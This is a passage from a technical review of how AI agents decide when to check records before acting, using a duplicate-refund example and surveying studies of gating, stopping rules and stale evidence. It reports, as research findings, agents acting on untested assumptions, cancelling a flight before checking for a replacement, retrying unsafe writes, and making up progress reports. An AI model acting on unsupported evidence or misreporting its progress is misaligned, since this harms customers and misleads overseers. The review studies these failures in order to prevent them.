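where e is an information-gathering action, Iₑ is the evidence the agent has after taking it, and c(e) is its cost. One of the options is to commit now, which costs nothing and adds no evidence. V is the expected value of the decision that this particular agent would go on to make. C2's record is therefore worth nothing to an agent that would open it and ignore it. The rule can also rank only the actions the harness provides. If there is no tool for opening charge records, even a perfect estimate of their value won't get the agent to C2's.

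### Too little looking and too much

The early evidence that agents look too little came from software engineering. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents that reasoned at length about what their environment would do instead of trying things and checking the response. They found three patterns. Some agents kept planning without carrying out the plans. Some issued a chain of dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first had worked. Others ended the task based on a predicted outcome they had never tested. The last pattern is closest to an agent that refunds C2 without opening its record.

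The study ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and had Claude Sonnet 3.5 score 3,908 trajectories from 0 to 10 for this kind of overthinking. The scorer did not know whether the agent had solved the problem. Models trained to reason averaged 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Across models, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower for reasoning models and 16 lower for the others. These are correlations, and a weak model might both overthink and fail because it doesn't understand the code.

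OpenAI's o1 overthought slightly less at high reasoning effort than at low effort (average scores of 2.43 and 2.77), so longer reasoning was not simply the cause. Giving the high-effort version a built-in format for calling tools lowered its overthinking score to 1.05 and raised its success rate from 29.1% to 47.7%. Cuadron and colleagues doubted that the format alone could explain such a large gain, since it helped much less on another test. All the models tested are now old, so the study is better evidence that the failure exists than of how common it is today.

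The opposite concern is that agents call tools they don't need. In *Position*, an opinion paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should use an external tool only when it cannot reliably complete the task by reasoning over what it already has. In one of their examples, an agent asked whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers shouldn't look up either of them if it already knows the answer. Their simplest rule is to keep reasoning if the estimated chance of success without tools is at least a threshold α, and otherwise to use a tool.

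Wang and colleagues argue partly from efficiency, but they also claim that unnecessary tool use holds back an agent's development. An agent that always looks up what it could have worked out gets no practice at working it out. That could matter while a model is in training, but it matters much less at a refund desk, where the model usually stays fixed and the company mainly wants correct refunds. Wang and colleagues themselves say their position fits best where the main concern is developing intelligence and using tools efficiently.

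The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues also count excessive internal reasoning as a failure, and their criterion requires the lookup here because C2's status is neither in the model's memory nor in the context, which contains only C1's record. But the agent must estimate whether it can manage without a tool, and if it is confident and wrong, it will act without checking. The paper leaves α to the builder's tolerance for risk, whereas Howard's method derives it from costs, which gives 0.99 for the $50 refund with a perfect $0.50 check.

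Some evidence suggests that current agents look unnecessarily. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) cites Lee and colleagues, who found that language models pay for checks that cannot change their decision, and Sun and colleagues, who found that agents call tools they don't need. Zhang's own experiment examines a case in which looking does harm.

Free information normally can't make things worse for a single decision maker, who can always ignore it, unless looking removes an option. For example, opening a message may send a read receipt, and a laboratory test may use up the only sample. To isolate this effect, Zhang wrote 60 small stories in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once. Whatever the agent has read stays true, so it can no longer change that part of the past. In one story, a dance troupe needs a golden dragon head that someone probably forgot to load onto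 a van. If the agent goes back without looking, it can load the head and has a 100% chance of success. If it first looks at a photo taken after the van left, its chance falls to 30%, because there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head still in the hall, and the agent can then no longer load it.

In the 30 stories with such a trap, the best policy never reads the harmful record. DeepSeek Flash read it in 4% of runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56%. Sonnet succeeded in 67% of runs, while the best policy would have succeeded in 91%. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seemed to understand the rule, since after reading a trap they almost always either gave up on the blocked change or tried it while noting that it would fail. But they didn't apply the rule before looking. One reminder in the instructions cut their trap reads by a third to a half. Putting a reminder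 under every record lowered the rates to between 1% and 6%, and the models still read the records they needed.

Few records at a refund desk work this way, and the consequences of reading are far more explicit in the stories than in real tools. Still, builders should not assume that every tool labelled "read" is harmless. A warning probably belongs next to the tool it concerns, though this is Zhang's hypothesis and the experiment did not test it on real tools.

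### Giving the agent the odds and the costs

An agent may misjudge whether to check something because it doesn't know the probabilities or because it can't reason about them. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tried to separate these two problems in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. Their method estimates the probabilities, puts them in the agent's prompt along with the costs, and lets the agent decide whether to look. All their experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

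The first test was a puzzle with three boxes, one of which contained a prize. The agent could open a box to check it or commit to one, and each check multiplied the eventual reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1. The best strategy is to check boxes from most to least probable and commit as soon as one box's probability exceeds γ. When the model could reason before answering, it followed this strategy in 23% of 100 puzzles without the probabilities in its prompt and in 94% with them.

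Some of that gain is unsurprising, because a model can't follow a strategy based on probabilities it doesn't have. But the model also needed to reason before answering. A version that had the probabilities but could not reason first matched the best strategy only 20% of the time.

The second test used 1,000 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. The agent could answer from memory or retrieve a document first, and retrieval multiplied its reward by a discount between 0.1 and 0.65. It should retrieve when

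p_ret × γ ≥ p_mem

where p_ret is the chance of a correct answer after retrieval and p_mem is the chance from memory. The model's stated confidence was almost useless as an estimate of p_mem, with a calibration error of 0.618. Ding and colleagues fitted a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy on separate questions, which cut the error to 0.029.

| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Average reward |
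|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent without the estimates | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Agent with the estimates | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The estimates made the agent's choices follow the rule much more closely but raised its reward by only 0.01. The agent already did fairly well without them, perhaps because it had some sense of which facts it knew.

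In the third test, the agent had to write code to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one formatting detail at a time or just run its code. A tiny separate model used clues in the filename to estimate the probabilities of different formats, and its estimates were right about two-thirds of the time. Giving the agent these probabilities raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.240 without further training, and from 0.259 to 0.268 when Ding and colleagues also trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Without the probabilities, the trained agent learned to always test the format before its first attempt, even when testing was penalised much more than a quick attempt.

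Ding and colleagues treat this fixed habit as a failure, which it was by their measure of reward. But the agent with the habit was the most accurate version, at 99.7%, compared with 99.1% for the trained agent that received the probabilities. A company that issues refunds might reasonably prefer the more accurate agent.

The difference arises because these tasks penalise looking but not being wrong. A wrong answer scores zero, the same as no answer. If retrieval gives a 58% chance of success and halves the reward, the rule is to answer from memory whenever the agent is more than 29% sure. That threshold is far too low for issuing refunds. The method can accommodate other penalties, but the experiments don't show how well an agent would use the probabilities when a mistake is penalised a hundred times as heavily as a check.

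### Weighing the consequences

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gates actions mainly by how serious a mistake would be. The Consequence-Aware Selective Execution Layer (CASEL) sits between the agent and its tools and handles each proposed call as follows.

1. It estimates the probability that the call is wrong, calibrated against past actions, and multiplies it by a consequence score between 0 and 1. The consequence score starts from a fixed severity for the tool and rises or falls with the scope of the call, such as the amount of money or the number of records.
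2. If the user's intention is too ambiguous, CASEL asks for clarification.
3. If the evidence is too old and the agent can refresh it, CASEL has the agent read it again.
4. Otherwise, it uses the action's reversibility to work out which interventions are possible. A trial run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, requires a reversible change or a tool with a test mode. Human approval is for changes that nobody can undo, or that someone can only compensate for. If the risk exceeds a set threshold, CASEL also rules out immediate execution.
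5. It chooses the remaining option with the lowest total cost.

The total cost of option m is

J(m) = γₘ p̂ĉ + λk(m) + μq(m)

where p̂ is the estimated probability of failure, ĉ is the consequence score, and γₘ is the share of errors that get past the intervention. The other terms are the costs of computation and of involving a person.

This is a version of Howard's comparison. In CASEL's simulation, verification lets 42% of errors through and uses one unit of computation, at a nominal price of 0.02. Leaving aside the cost of involving a person, verification beats immediate execution when 0.58 × p̂ĉ is greater than 0.02, which means p̂ĉ must be above about 0.034. This rule can treat two calls differently even when each has a 10% chance of being wrong, which a gate based only on uncertainty could not do. A refund with a consequence score of 0.8 has a risk of 0.08 and is verified first, while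 a search with a score of 0.1 has a risk of 0.01 and runs immediately.

Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in a simulation that contains no language model. The simulation generates actions with known probabilities of failure and gives each gate noisy estimates of those probabilities. They ran it 20 times, each time with 6,000 trajectories of 20 actions. Of the actions, 58% only read data, 28% made reversible changes and 14% made irreversible ones. A trajectory counted as harmful if at least one action with a true consequence of 0.45 or more went wrong.

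| Gate | Harmful trajectories | Trajectories with no failed action | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.76% | 29.48% | 0% |
| Verify the most uncertain actions | 19.25% | 47.78% | 0% |
| Verify every action | 15.47% | 58.81% | 0% |
| Rank by uncertainty, all interventions | 14.75% | 48.79% | 6.9% |
| CASEL with a risk budget | 11.82% | 45.82% | 4.3% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 47.01% | 8.7% |
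| Rank by probability × consequence, all interventions | 5.82% | 46.26% | 12.6% |
| Rank by consequence, all interventions | 4.38% | 43.54% | 13.8% |

All these gates used the same amount of computation, except "none" and "verify every action". CASEL roughly halved the rate of harmful trajectories, from 14.75% with the uncertainty-ranked gate that had the same interventions available to 7.02%. A simpler gate, which multiplied probability by consequence and gave the riskiest actions the strongest intervention available, did slightly better at 5.82%, but it sent 45% more actions to a person. CASEL's more elaborate calculation therefore reduced human review without reducing harm any further, and a company with enough reviewers could use the simpler gate instead.

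Most of CASEL's advantage came from sandboxes and human approval. When Zhang and colleagues restricted it to verification, the intervention closest to gathering evidence, the rate of harmful trajectories rose to 15.53%, almost the same as for verifying every action. Consequence weighting still helped, because it needed only about half the computation. But no way of choosing which actions to verify could lower that rate much further, because the simulation assumes that verification misses 42% of errors.

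The risk budget keeps a running total of the risk from actions that the agent executes directly, and once the total reaches a limit, further actions need an intervention. With the same amount of computation, it raised the rate of harmful trajectories from 7.02% to 11.82%. When the budget ran out late in a trajectory, the gate intervened on low-risk actions just because they came last. The budget's mathematical guarantee also requires that the gate never underestimate the risk of an action it executes directly, but the gate underestimated the risk for 54% of these actions.

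These results depend on how well the interventions work, which Zhang and colleagues assumed instead of measuring. In the simulation, a sandbox lets through 15% of errors and a human reviewer only 4%. A tired reviewer who approves hundreds of refunds a day may miss many more. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every intervention, CASEL's rate of harmful trajectories tripled from 7.02% to 21.0%, compared with 24.3% for the uncertainty-ranked gate. CASEL still did better, but most of its advantage disappeared. It is reasonable to conclude that consequence should influence where checks go, but not that a real agent would match the 7.02% rate.

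The simulation also never used the design's rule for stale evidence or its option of abstaining. Zhang and colleagues tested the ambiguity rule separately, by making the user's intention unclear in 10% of actions. Asking for clarification lowered the rate of harmful trajectories from 19.1% to 8.4%, assuming that a question resolves 95% of such errors.

### What a guarantee costs

A company might want more than a sensible threshold. It might want a statistical guarantee that, among the actions its gate allows without a check, average harm stays below some limit. CASEL includes a procedure for this. The builder chooses a list of candidate thresholds, collects past actions with known outcomes, and accepts a threshold only if

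R̂ + √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ) ≤ ε

where R̂ is the average harm observed among actions that the gate would have executed directly, n is the number of those actions, K is the number of candidate thresholds, and ε is the limit. The guarantee fails with probability at most δ. The square root is a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from the true average. K appears because a builder who tries many thresholds is more likely to find one that looks safe by luck.

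Suppose the builder tries 20 thresholds and wants 90% confidence that average harm is at most 1%. Even if none of the past actions did any harm, the margin itself must be no larger than 0.01, so

n ≥ ln(20/0.1) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 26,500.

If the observed harm is 0.5%, only half of the limit is left for the margin, so about 106,000 records are needed. A limit of 0.1% with no observed harm requires about 2.6 million records.

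Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds for rare events. If the records show no harm at all, a builder should use a direct calculation, which needs far fewer records. A gate with a true average harm above 1% would produce n harmless records with a probability below 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 0.005 (the 10% allowance divided among 20 thresholds) at about 530 records. The number needed is still large when errors are very expensive. The $50,000 action required a chance of error below 0.00001, and certifying that would take around 530,000 harmless records, even with the direct calculation.

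In CASEL's own test, most of each certified limit was safety margin at the sample sizes used. With 40,000 records per repetition, one from each trajectory, the procedure could certify a limit of 1.4% but nothing lower. At that setting, the gate executed 62.3% of actions directly, and their true average harm was 0.35%. With 160,000 records, the procedure could certify 0.9% in every repetition. True harm never exceeded the certified limit.

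The records must also be independent. Errors within a single run tend to be linked, so counting ten of its steps as ten pieces of evidence would make the margin too small. CASEL therefore takes one random step from each run. The agent would execute only 62.3% of those steps directly, so collecting 26,500 usable records takes about 42,500 runs. Someone also has to establish the correct outcome of each sampled step.

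The guarantee covers the average error rate across everything the gate lets through, so it can hide a small group of actions with a dangerously high error rate. Suppose 5% of refunds involve a foreign currency, and the agent gets 15% of those wrong but only 0.25% of the rest. The overall error rate is just under 1%, so the gate meets a 1% limit. A builder who cares about foreign-currency refunds needs a separate guarantee for them, based on its own set of records.

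After the builder collects the records, a new model, a redesigned payment tool or a fraud campaign can change which actions the agent proposes and how often they are wrong. The old guarantee then no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues recommend monitoring for such drift and choosing a new threshold when it appears. They cite RAGScope, a gate for answers based on retrieved documents, which worked poorly on new sources but recovered after recalibration with 100 to 200 labelled examples. That many examples may be enough to make a threshold useful again, but certifying a 1% limit takes many more.

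A valid guarantee of this kind limits harm but can still allow unsupported actions. A refund based on C1's record that happens to be correct counts as zero loss, so enough of these refunds would help certify a threshold that allows them. To limit unsupported actions, the builder would have to label each record by whether the trajectory contained the required evidence about C2, and apply the same inequality to those labels.

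## Choosing where to look and when to stop

Once a gate has fired, the agent has to look in the right place. If a customer writes "please refund the extra charge" and two charges fit, only the customer can say which one they mean. But the customer may be wrong about whether that charge is a duplicate, whether the refund policy covers it and whether someone has already refunded it, so the agent should check those facts in the company's records.

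### The user or the records

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PROUR, a system that chooses at each step whether to ask the user or check records. Its example is an airline customer who wants a later flight. If the agent can only ask questions, it finds out what "later" means but also asks the customer for a ticket number that a lookup would have provided. An agent that can only check records finds the reservation and the available flights, but books the wrong flight because it never asks what "later" means.

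PROUR starts by sampling five guesses at what the user wants. Under each guess, it estimates how likely each possible next action is to be the right one. Let p_k be the probabilities under guess k, p̄ their average over all K guesses, and H the entropy. Then

user-side uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

world-side uncertainty = (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

The first quantity measures how much the guesses disagree about what to do. The second measures how unsure the agent would still be if it knew what the user wanted.

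Suppose the agent has two equally likely guesses about what the user means. If one guess leads with certainty to refunding C2 and the other to refunding C1, the user-side uncertainty is 1 bit and the world-side uncertainty is 0, so the agent should ask the user. If both guesses leave the agent evenly split between refunding C2 and declining, the user-side uncertainty is 0 and the world-side uncertainty is 1 bit, so the agent should open C2's record. The total is 1 bit in both cases, so a single uncertainty score could not be used to choose between asking and looking. The paper calls the user-side part aleatoric, although a question can remove it.

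When user-side uncertainty is above 0.25, PROUR asks the user a question. Otherwise, it checks the records with read-only tools if world-side uncertainty is above 0.20, and acts if it isn't. PROUR considers asking the user first because the right record often depends on what the user wants. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes the questions. Its training rewarded questions whose answers made the user's true goal, or the correct next action, easier to predict.

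Li, Zhang and colleagues tested PROUR on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The agent was Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Best earlier method (Ask-before-Plan) | 23.2% | 24.0% | 23.6% | 23.5 |
| PROUR, asking the user only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
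| PROUR, checking records only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| A prompted model chooses the source | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

The other earlier methods averaged between 20.9% and 22.9%. One of them, from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), questions only the user. PROUR extends the training method from that paper.

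On retail tasks, checking records alone did slightly worse than doing nothing extra. This is surprising because, when the researchers classified 19,022 uncertain steps from older τ-bench runs, 89.1% needed information from the world and only 10.9% from the user. Perhaps the rare questions to the user matter more, since an agent that has misunderstood the request will look up the wrong things. On airline tasks, checking records alone did as well as PROUR, differing by about one run in 150.

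With a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised average success from 37.1% to 48.2%. The same system with an untrained question writer reached 46.9%, so most of the gain did not depend on training the question writer. The thresholds depend on the model. When GLM-4-32B ran the agent, new thresholds raised success from 33.3% to 37.0%. Each routing decision takes about 30 model calls.

Like other uncertainty triggers, PROUR would let an agent issue a refund it is confident about but has no evidence for, so a list of required facts is still useful. Beside each fact, a builder can note whether the agent may confirm it by asking the customer or by checking a record.

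### Acquire, transform or probe

Even the right source may lack the evidence or hold it in an unusable form. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan distinguish three modes of gathering evidence, which a software task can illustrate. Suppose an agent is about to release a fix for a checkout page that sometimes charges customers twice. It *acquires* evidence by reading the bug report and the payment code. It *transforms* evidence by merging the logs of two servers into one timeline, which might show that the second charge always follows a timeout. It *probes* by forcing a timeout in a test copy of the shop, first with the old code and then with the new, and counting the charges.

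Only the probe can show that the fix works. If the gate offered only search, the agent would look for evidence that does not exist yet. It would find documentation, similar bugs and passing tests for the previous version. It might then search until its budget ran out, or accept one of these results as a substitute and release the fix. The second outcome is arguably worse, because the trajectory would look well researched.

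A required fact should therefore come with the kind of evidence that can establish it. Showing that a test passes on this version requires running it on this version, while a record is enough to show that C2 is a duplicate. Liu and colleagues give a similar example from ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, where an agent can find out whether an unknown material conducts electricity by building a circuit with it.

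Transforming and probing have their own risks. A summary that reads "two charges of $49.99" may drop the detail that they belong to different orders, so the agent should be able to access the originals. A test copy may lack the slow network that caused the timeouts. Questioning a person or another agent can change the behaviour under study. The paper presents an argument but no experiment. According to the paper, none of the systems it discusses yet chooses among all three modes and justifies both acting and stopping.

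### Combining documents with a user's answers

*INFOGATHERER* (2026) presents a system that retrieves documents, questions the user and combines the evidence from both. It uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which can assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Belief assigned to the set of all possibilities means "don't know".

In a simplified example with one variable, C2 might be a duplicate, a second purchase or a subscription renewal. A payment guide suggests that two equal charges within a minute are usually duplicates, so the system puts 0.6 on "duplicate" and 0.4 on "don't know". The customer then says they ordered only once. That counts against a second purchase but not a renewal, so for this answer the system puts 0.7 on the set {duplicate, renewal} and 0.3 on "don't know". To combine the two sources, the system multiplies each value from the guide by each value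 from the answer and assigns the product to the outcomes their two sets share.

| | Answer: {duplicate, renewal}, 0.7 | Answer: don't know, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Guide: duplicate, 0.6 | duplicate, 0.42 | duplicate, 0.18 |
| Guide: don't know, 0.4 | {duplicate, renewal}, 0.28 | don't know, 0.12 |

To decide whether to stop, the system turns these beliefs into probabilities by splitting the belief on each set equally among its members. The probability of a duplicate is 0.60 + 0.28/2 + 0.12/3 = 0.78. That is below the 0.85 threshold, so the system asks another question. It starts with questions that should break up belief on large sets, then asks ones that separate the specific possibilities that remain. If the customer now says they have no subscription, and this puts 0.8 on {duplicate, second purchase}, the probability of a duplicate rises to about 0.91 and the system stops asking questions.

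Contradictory evidence lowers the system's confidence. If the customer had instead admitted to ordering twice, and that answer had assigned 0.9 to "second purchase", then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the belief would fall on contradictory combinations. InfoGatherer moves that 0.54 to "don't know", which leaves a second purchase at 55%. Dempster's original rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which would give 81%.

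The stopping rule is less cautious than the theory behind it. With only two possibilities, half of the belief on "don't know" counts toward "duplicate", so 0.70 on "duplicate" and 0.30 on "don't know" give 0.85. The system would then stop with almost a third of its belief uncommitted. A gate on refunds could instead require 0.85 on "duplicate" alone. In the example above, the belief on "duplicate" is 0.82 after both answers, so the agent would have to keep looking.

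*INFOGATHERER* reports tests on 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA and 211 legal ones from BarExamQA. The researchers removed details from each question and gave them to a language model that played the patient or client. If the system was still unsure after 15 turns, it abstained. With GPT-5-nano, it correctly answered 69.3% of the medical questions and 66.5% of the legal ones, in an average of 7.4 and 5.9 turns. A version that used ordinary probabilities instead of sets of possibilities got 67.5% and 61.3%, so the sets helped more in law. Replacing the retrieved textbooks with a reference text that the model wrote itself raised the success rate to 74.6% in medicine but lowered it to 64.1% in law.

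All the questions were multiple-choice, so the system always had the full set of possible answers. As in Ding and colleagues' tests, a wrong answer scored the same as no answer.

### Recognising when a search is over

Most searches have no fixed list of answers to narrow down. Agents can repeat the same query long after it has stopped helping, or settle for the first plausible result. For example, *CAVEAT* (2026) found that in all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on a hard shopping test, the agent stopped on the first of 88 pages.

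Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, describe search as a decision problem in which the agent faces more information than it can read. Each tool call reveals a fragment of that information but carries a penalty, and the agent tries to maximise its chance of success minus the total penalty. The researchers add two parts to the harness to help the agent do this.

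The first is a running list of established facts and open questions. After each step, a short model call updates the list, and the harness limits it to a handful of items. The list replaces the raw history in the agent's context, so an unanswered question stays visible.

The second part, an *exhaustion gate*, stops the search without asking the model whether it has finished. It measures the similarity between the latest query and recent ones by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across them. "C2 refund status" and "refund status charge C2" share three of four distinct words, so their similarity is 0.75. The gate also measures what share of the retrieved passages is new. In the best configuration, it fires when similarity is at least 0.6 and no more than 30% of passages are new for two rounds in a row, and the agent must then answer.

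Kausik and colleagues tested both parts on four agent designs, using questions about long conversations, Wikipedia articles and code. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model. On Wikipedia questions that require several linked facts, adding a list written as free text raised ReAct's score from 29.6% to 36.8%. Removing the history without adding a list lowered the score to 12.2%.

The exhaustion gate raised average scores by 1.1 points on conversations, 2.8 on Wikipedia and 6.9 on code. It had its largest effect on code questions with IRCoT, which alternates reasoning with retrieval. For that setting, the table compares the gate with two prompts used to ask a model whether the search had stalled.

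| Who decides to stop | Change in score | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion gate | +16.2 points | −39% |
| Model, told to continue by default | −3.3 points | +159% |
| Model, given no default | −5.0 points | −56% |

This is the most favourable case. On ReAct, the gate slightly increased token use, and its gains were between 0.2 and 2.3 points.

The best form of the list may also differ for a refund desk. Free text scored better overall than a fixed format with separate fields for facts and questions. But 440 of the conversation questions had no answer, because they named the wrong person. In one, agents were asked what Melanie's grandmother gave her, when the gift in the conversation was for someone else. One agent replied "a necklace", the same mistake as using C1's amount for C2. On these questions, the fixed format beat free text by 4 to 15 points with all four designs.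 A builder who mainly wants to prevent unsupported refunds might therefore prefer the fixed format.

Models are much better at judging a single search result than at deciding when to stop searching. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant text. The agents called its results useless 97–100% of the time, yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. The researchers then had the harness count these judgments and, after the fifth, remove every option except answering. This raised success with the broken tool for every model. It seems best to ask the model whether each result helped and have the harness count its judgments.

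Both of these rules end by making the agent answer, which is dangerous if answering means issuing a refund. When the harness forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, but those answers came largely from memory or guesswork. Answering this way improves a quiz score, but a refund issued on the same basis would be unsupported. Before a consequential action, an agent that has exhausted its search should try another source or decline to act.

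An exhaustion gate can't catch an agent that stops too early. *Harness-Search* (2026) treats the decision to stop as a proposal. A second model tries to write the answer from the evidence collected so far and checks that nothing is missing, that the evidence supports the answer and that the pieces fit together. If any check fails, the second model names the gap and the search continues. This again relies on a model's judgment, but the model has to identify a specific missing fact, and a list of required evidence can make that easier.

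### Missing, stale and contradictory evidence

Suppose the agent must confirm that nobody has already refunded C2, and its lookup returns nothing. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) requires the harness to label each piece of required evidence as resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. A timeout is a lookup error, so it gives no evidence about earlier refunds. An empty match means the search worked and found no refund. Whether that rules out an earlier refund depends on what the source covers. It probably does for a complete ledger of refunds, but not for a list of last week's emails.

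If a source fails, the agent should try another that could settle the same fact. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that agents don't always switch. They gave agents a broken search tool and a working backup, and mentioned the backup in the instructions. Two Qwen3 models switched after the first useless result, but by the fourth action Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions. A harness can force the switch by disabling the failed tool.

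When two sources disagree, the agent should look for the one with authority over the fact, such as the payment ledger for whether a refund was sent. A third source that copies one of the others adds no evidence, and a manipulated source can mislead the agent. If the records contradict the customer, the agent in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) can explain the conflict or ask about it before changing anything.

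Evidence can go out of date while an agent works. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, changed files just after agents had read them. With no warning, GLM 5.2 gave the correct current answer on 15 of 40 tasks. An alert that the file had changed raised this to 23. The agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file after the alert, and in 2 of the 8 where it saw the alert but didn't reread. The researchers' system, Concord, updates the old text in the agent's context or removes it and forces a new read. With Concord, all three models they tested answered all 40 tasks correctly. Concord doesn't correct summaries or plans that the agent has already based on the old text, so an agent could still follow a refund plan after the evidence for it had been corrected.

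Even if an agent rereads the data just before acting, the data can change before the action takes effect. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested 16 kinds of database change, such as granting someone access. When they inserted another change between the check and the write, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe write, whether or not there was a check first. The check has to be part of the write itself, so that nothing can change in between.

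They compared two such checks. A version check blocks the write if the record has changed at all, and it blocked 80% of the cases where the change was harmless. A condition check blocks the write only if a listed fact no longer holds, and it blocked none of those cases. Neither check allowed an unsafe write when the list covered the danger. But of the five dangers outside the list, such as an expired approval, the version check caught three and the condition check caught none. For C2, a version check would stop a refund because a colleague had added a note, and a condition check would miss a bank reversal that wasn't on its list.

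The information an agent gets when it is blocked affects what it does next. When no retry was safe, four small models still retried 48.2% of the time if the notice mentioned only a version change and came with a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried 1.6% of the time if they received the current record and the exact condition that had failed.

If the fact remains unsettled, the agent should decline before taking any action. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled a customer's flight, discovered that no suitable replacement existed, and only then reported the problem. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and decline in the other. The reasons to decline include failed tools and conflicting evidence. Neither stopping silently nor acting while expressing doubts counted as declining.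 The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models did so in fewer than half.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* distinguishes between declining for lack of evidence, asking the user to clarify a request, and passing the decision to a person. An agent that declines or hands off a decision because evidence is missing must name the missing item. For C2, to show a colleague which record to open, it might write: "I couldn't confirm that this charge is a duplicate, because the payment system didn't return its record and the order history doesn't show charges. I haven't issued a refund."

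## Building the check into instructions, code or training

A builder can put a rule such as "open C2's record before refunding it" in the agent's instructions, in the harness (the code that runs the agent), or in the model's training. The model might not follow a rule in its instructions. The harness can block the refund until the agent has opened the record. Training changes the model itself so that it looks things up more often, even where nobody has written a rule.

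### What Anthropic and OpenAI recommend

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers using current Claude models, includes a ready-made instruction for coding agents. It forbids the model to speculate about code it hasn't opened and tells it to read any file the user mentions before answering. But it allows claims without investigation when the model is "certain of the correct answer", which turns an evidence-required rule into an uncertainty-triggered one. An agent that is sure about C2 after reading only C1's record could skip the lookup without breaking the rule, so a refund desk that copies this instruction should leave out the exception.

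Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests a stricter check for actions. Before the model runs a command that restarts, deletes or reconfigures anything, it should check that the evidence "actually supports that specific action", because a familiar symptom can have a different cause. This is nearly the definition of a supported action, although the model still judges for itself whether the evidence is enough. To prevent needless checking, the guide also tells the model to act once it has enough information and not to re-derive facts it has already established. According to the general guide, bluntly telling Claude Opus 4.6 to use a tool whenever it is in doubt makes it call the tool too often.

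OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* favors action more strongly. One suggested prompt tells the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them and continue. Another tells it to stop for the user only if the task changes significantly, something blocks it, the user has a decision to make, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. At a refund desk, that last condition might make the agent pause before sending money. But it would then ask the customer, who can't settle whether C2 is a duplicate, so the instruction also has to name the record the agent should check.

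Both companies publish longer documents on how their models should behave, which treat uncertainty mainly as a question of what the user wants. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. In an explanation of the document, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update clarifying how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which comes closer to the problem with C2. Anthropic's counterpart, Claude's constitution, favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions, in a passage quoted in Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*.

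The most detailed advice is a block of instructions in Anthropic's general guide for agents that handle payments or financial records. Claude may report that someone made a check only if a tool result from the same session showed it before Claude acted. Otherwise, Claude must name the person who told it about the check. Claude must never release a payment itself, even when someone says they have approved it. Anthropic adds that the block "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and recommends that a person approve every call to a tool that can move money. An agent that should never pay anyone should have a tool for requesting payments but no tool for sending them.

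### How often instructions work

Anthropic's Fable 5 guide recommends telling the model to check each claim in a progress report against a tool result. Anthropic says this nearly eliminated made-up progress reports in its tests, even on tasks designed to provoke them, but the guide gives no figures. A report also comes after the action it describes, so checking it would not prevent a mistaken refund.

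*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* provides direct evidence on actions. Its 97 simulated banking tasks require the agent to verify a customer's identity before it changes anything. The researchers gave one version of the agent about 4,600 tokens of written procedures, which covered the conditions for each operation, the order of steps and how to search the bank's documents. They tested five models under two conditions, one where the agent received the documents it needed and one where it had to find them with an imperfect search tool.

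In three of the ten combinations, the agent without the extra procedures often made changes before verification. The table gives the share of tasks in which this happened at least once.

| Model and condition | Without procedures | With procedures |
|---|---|---|
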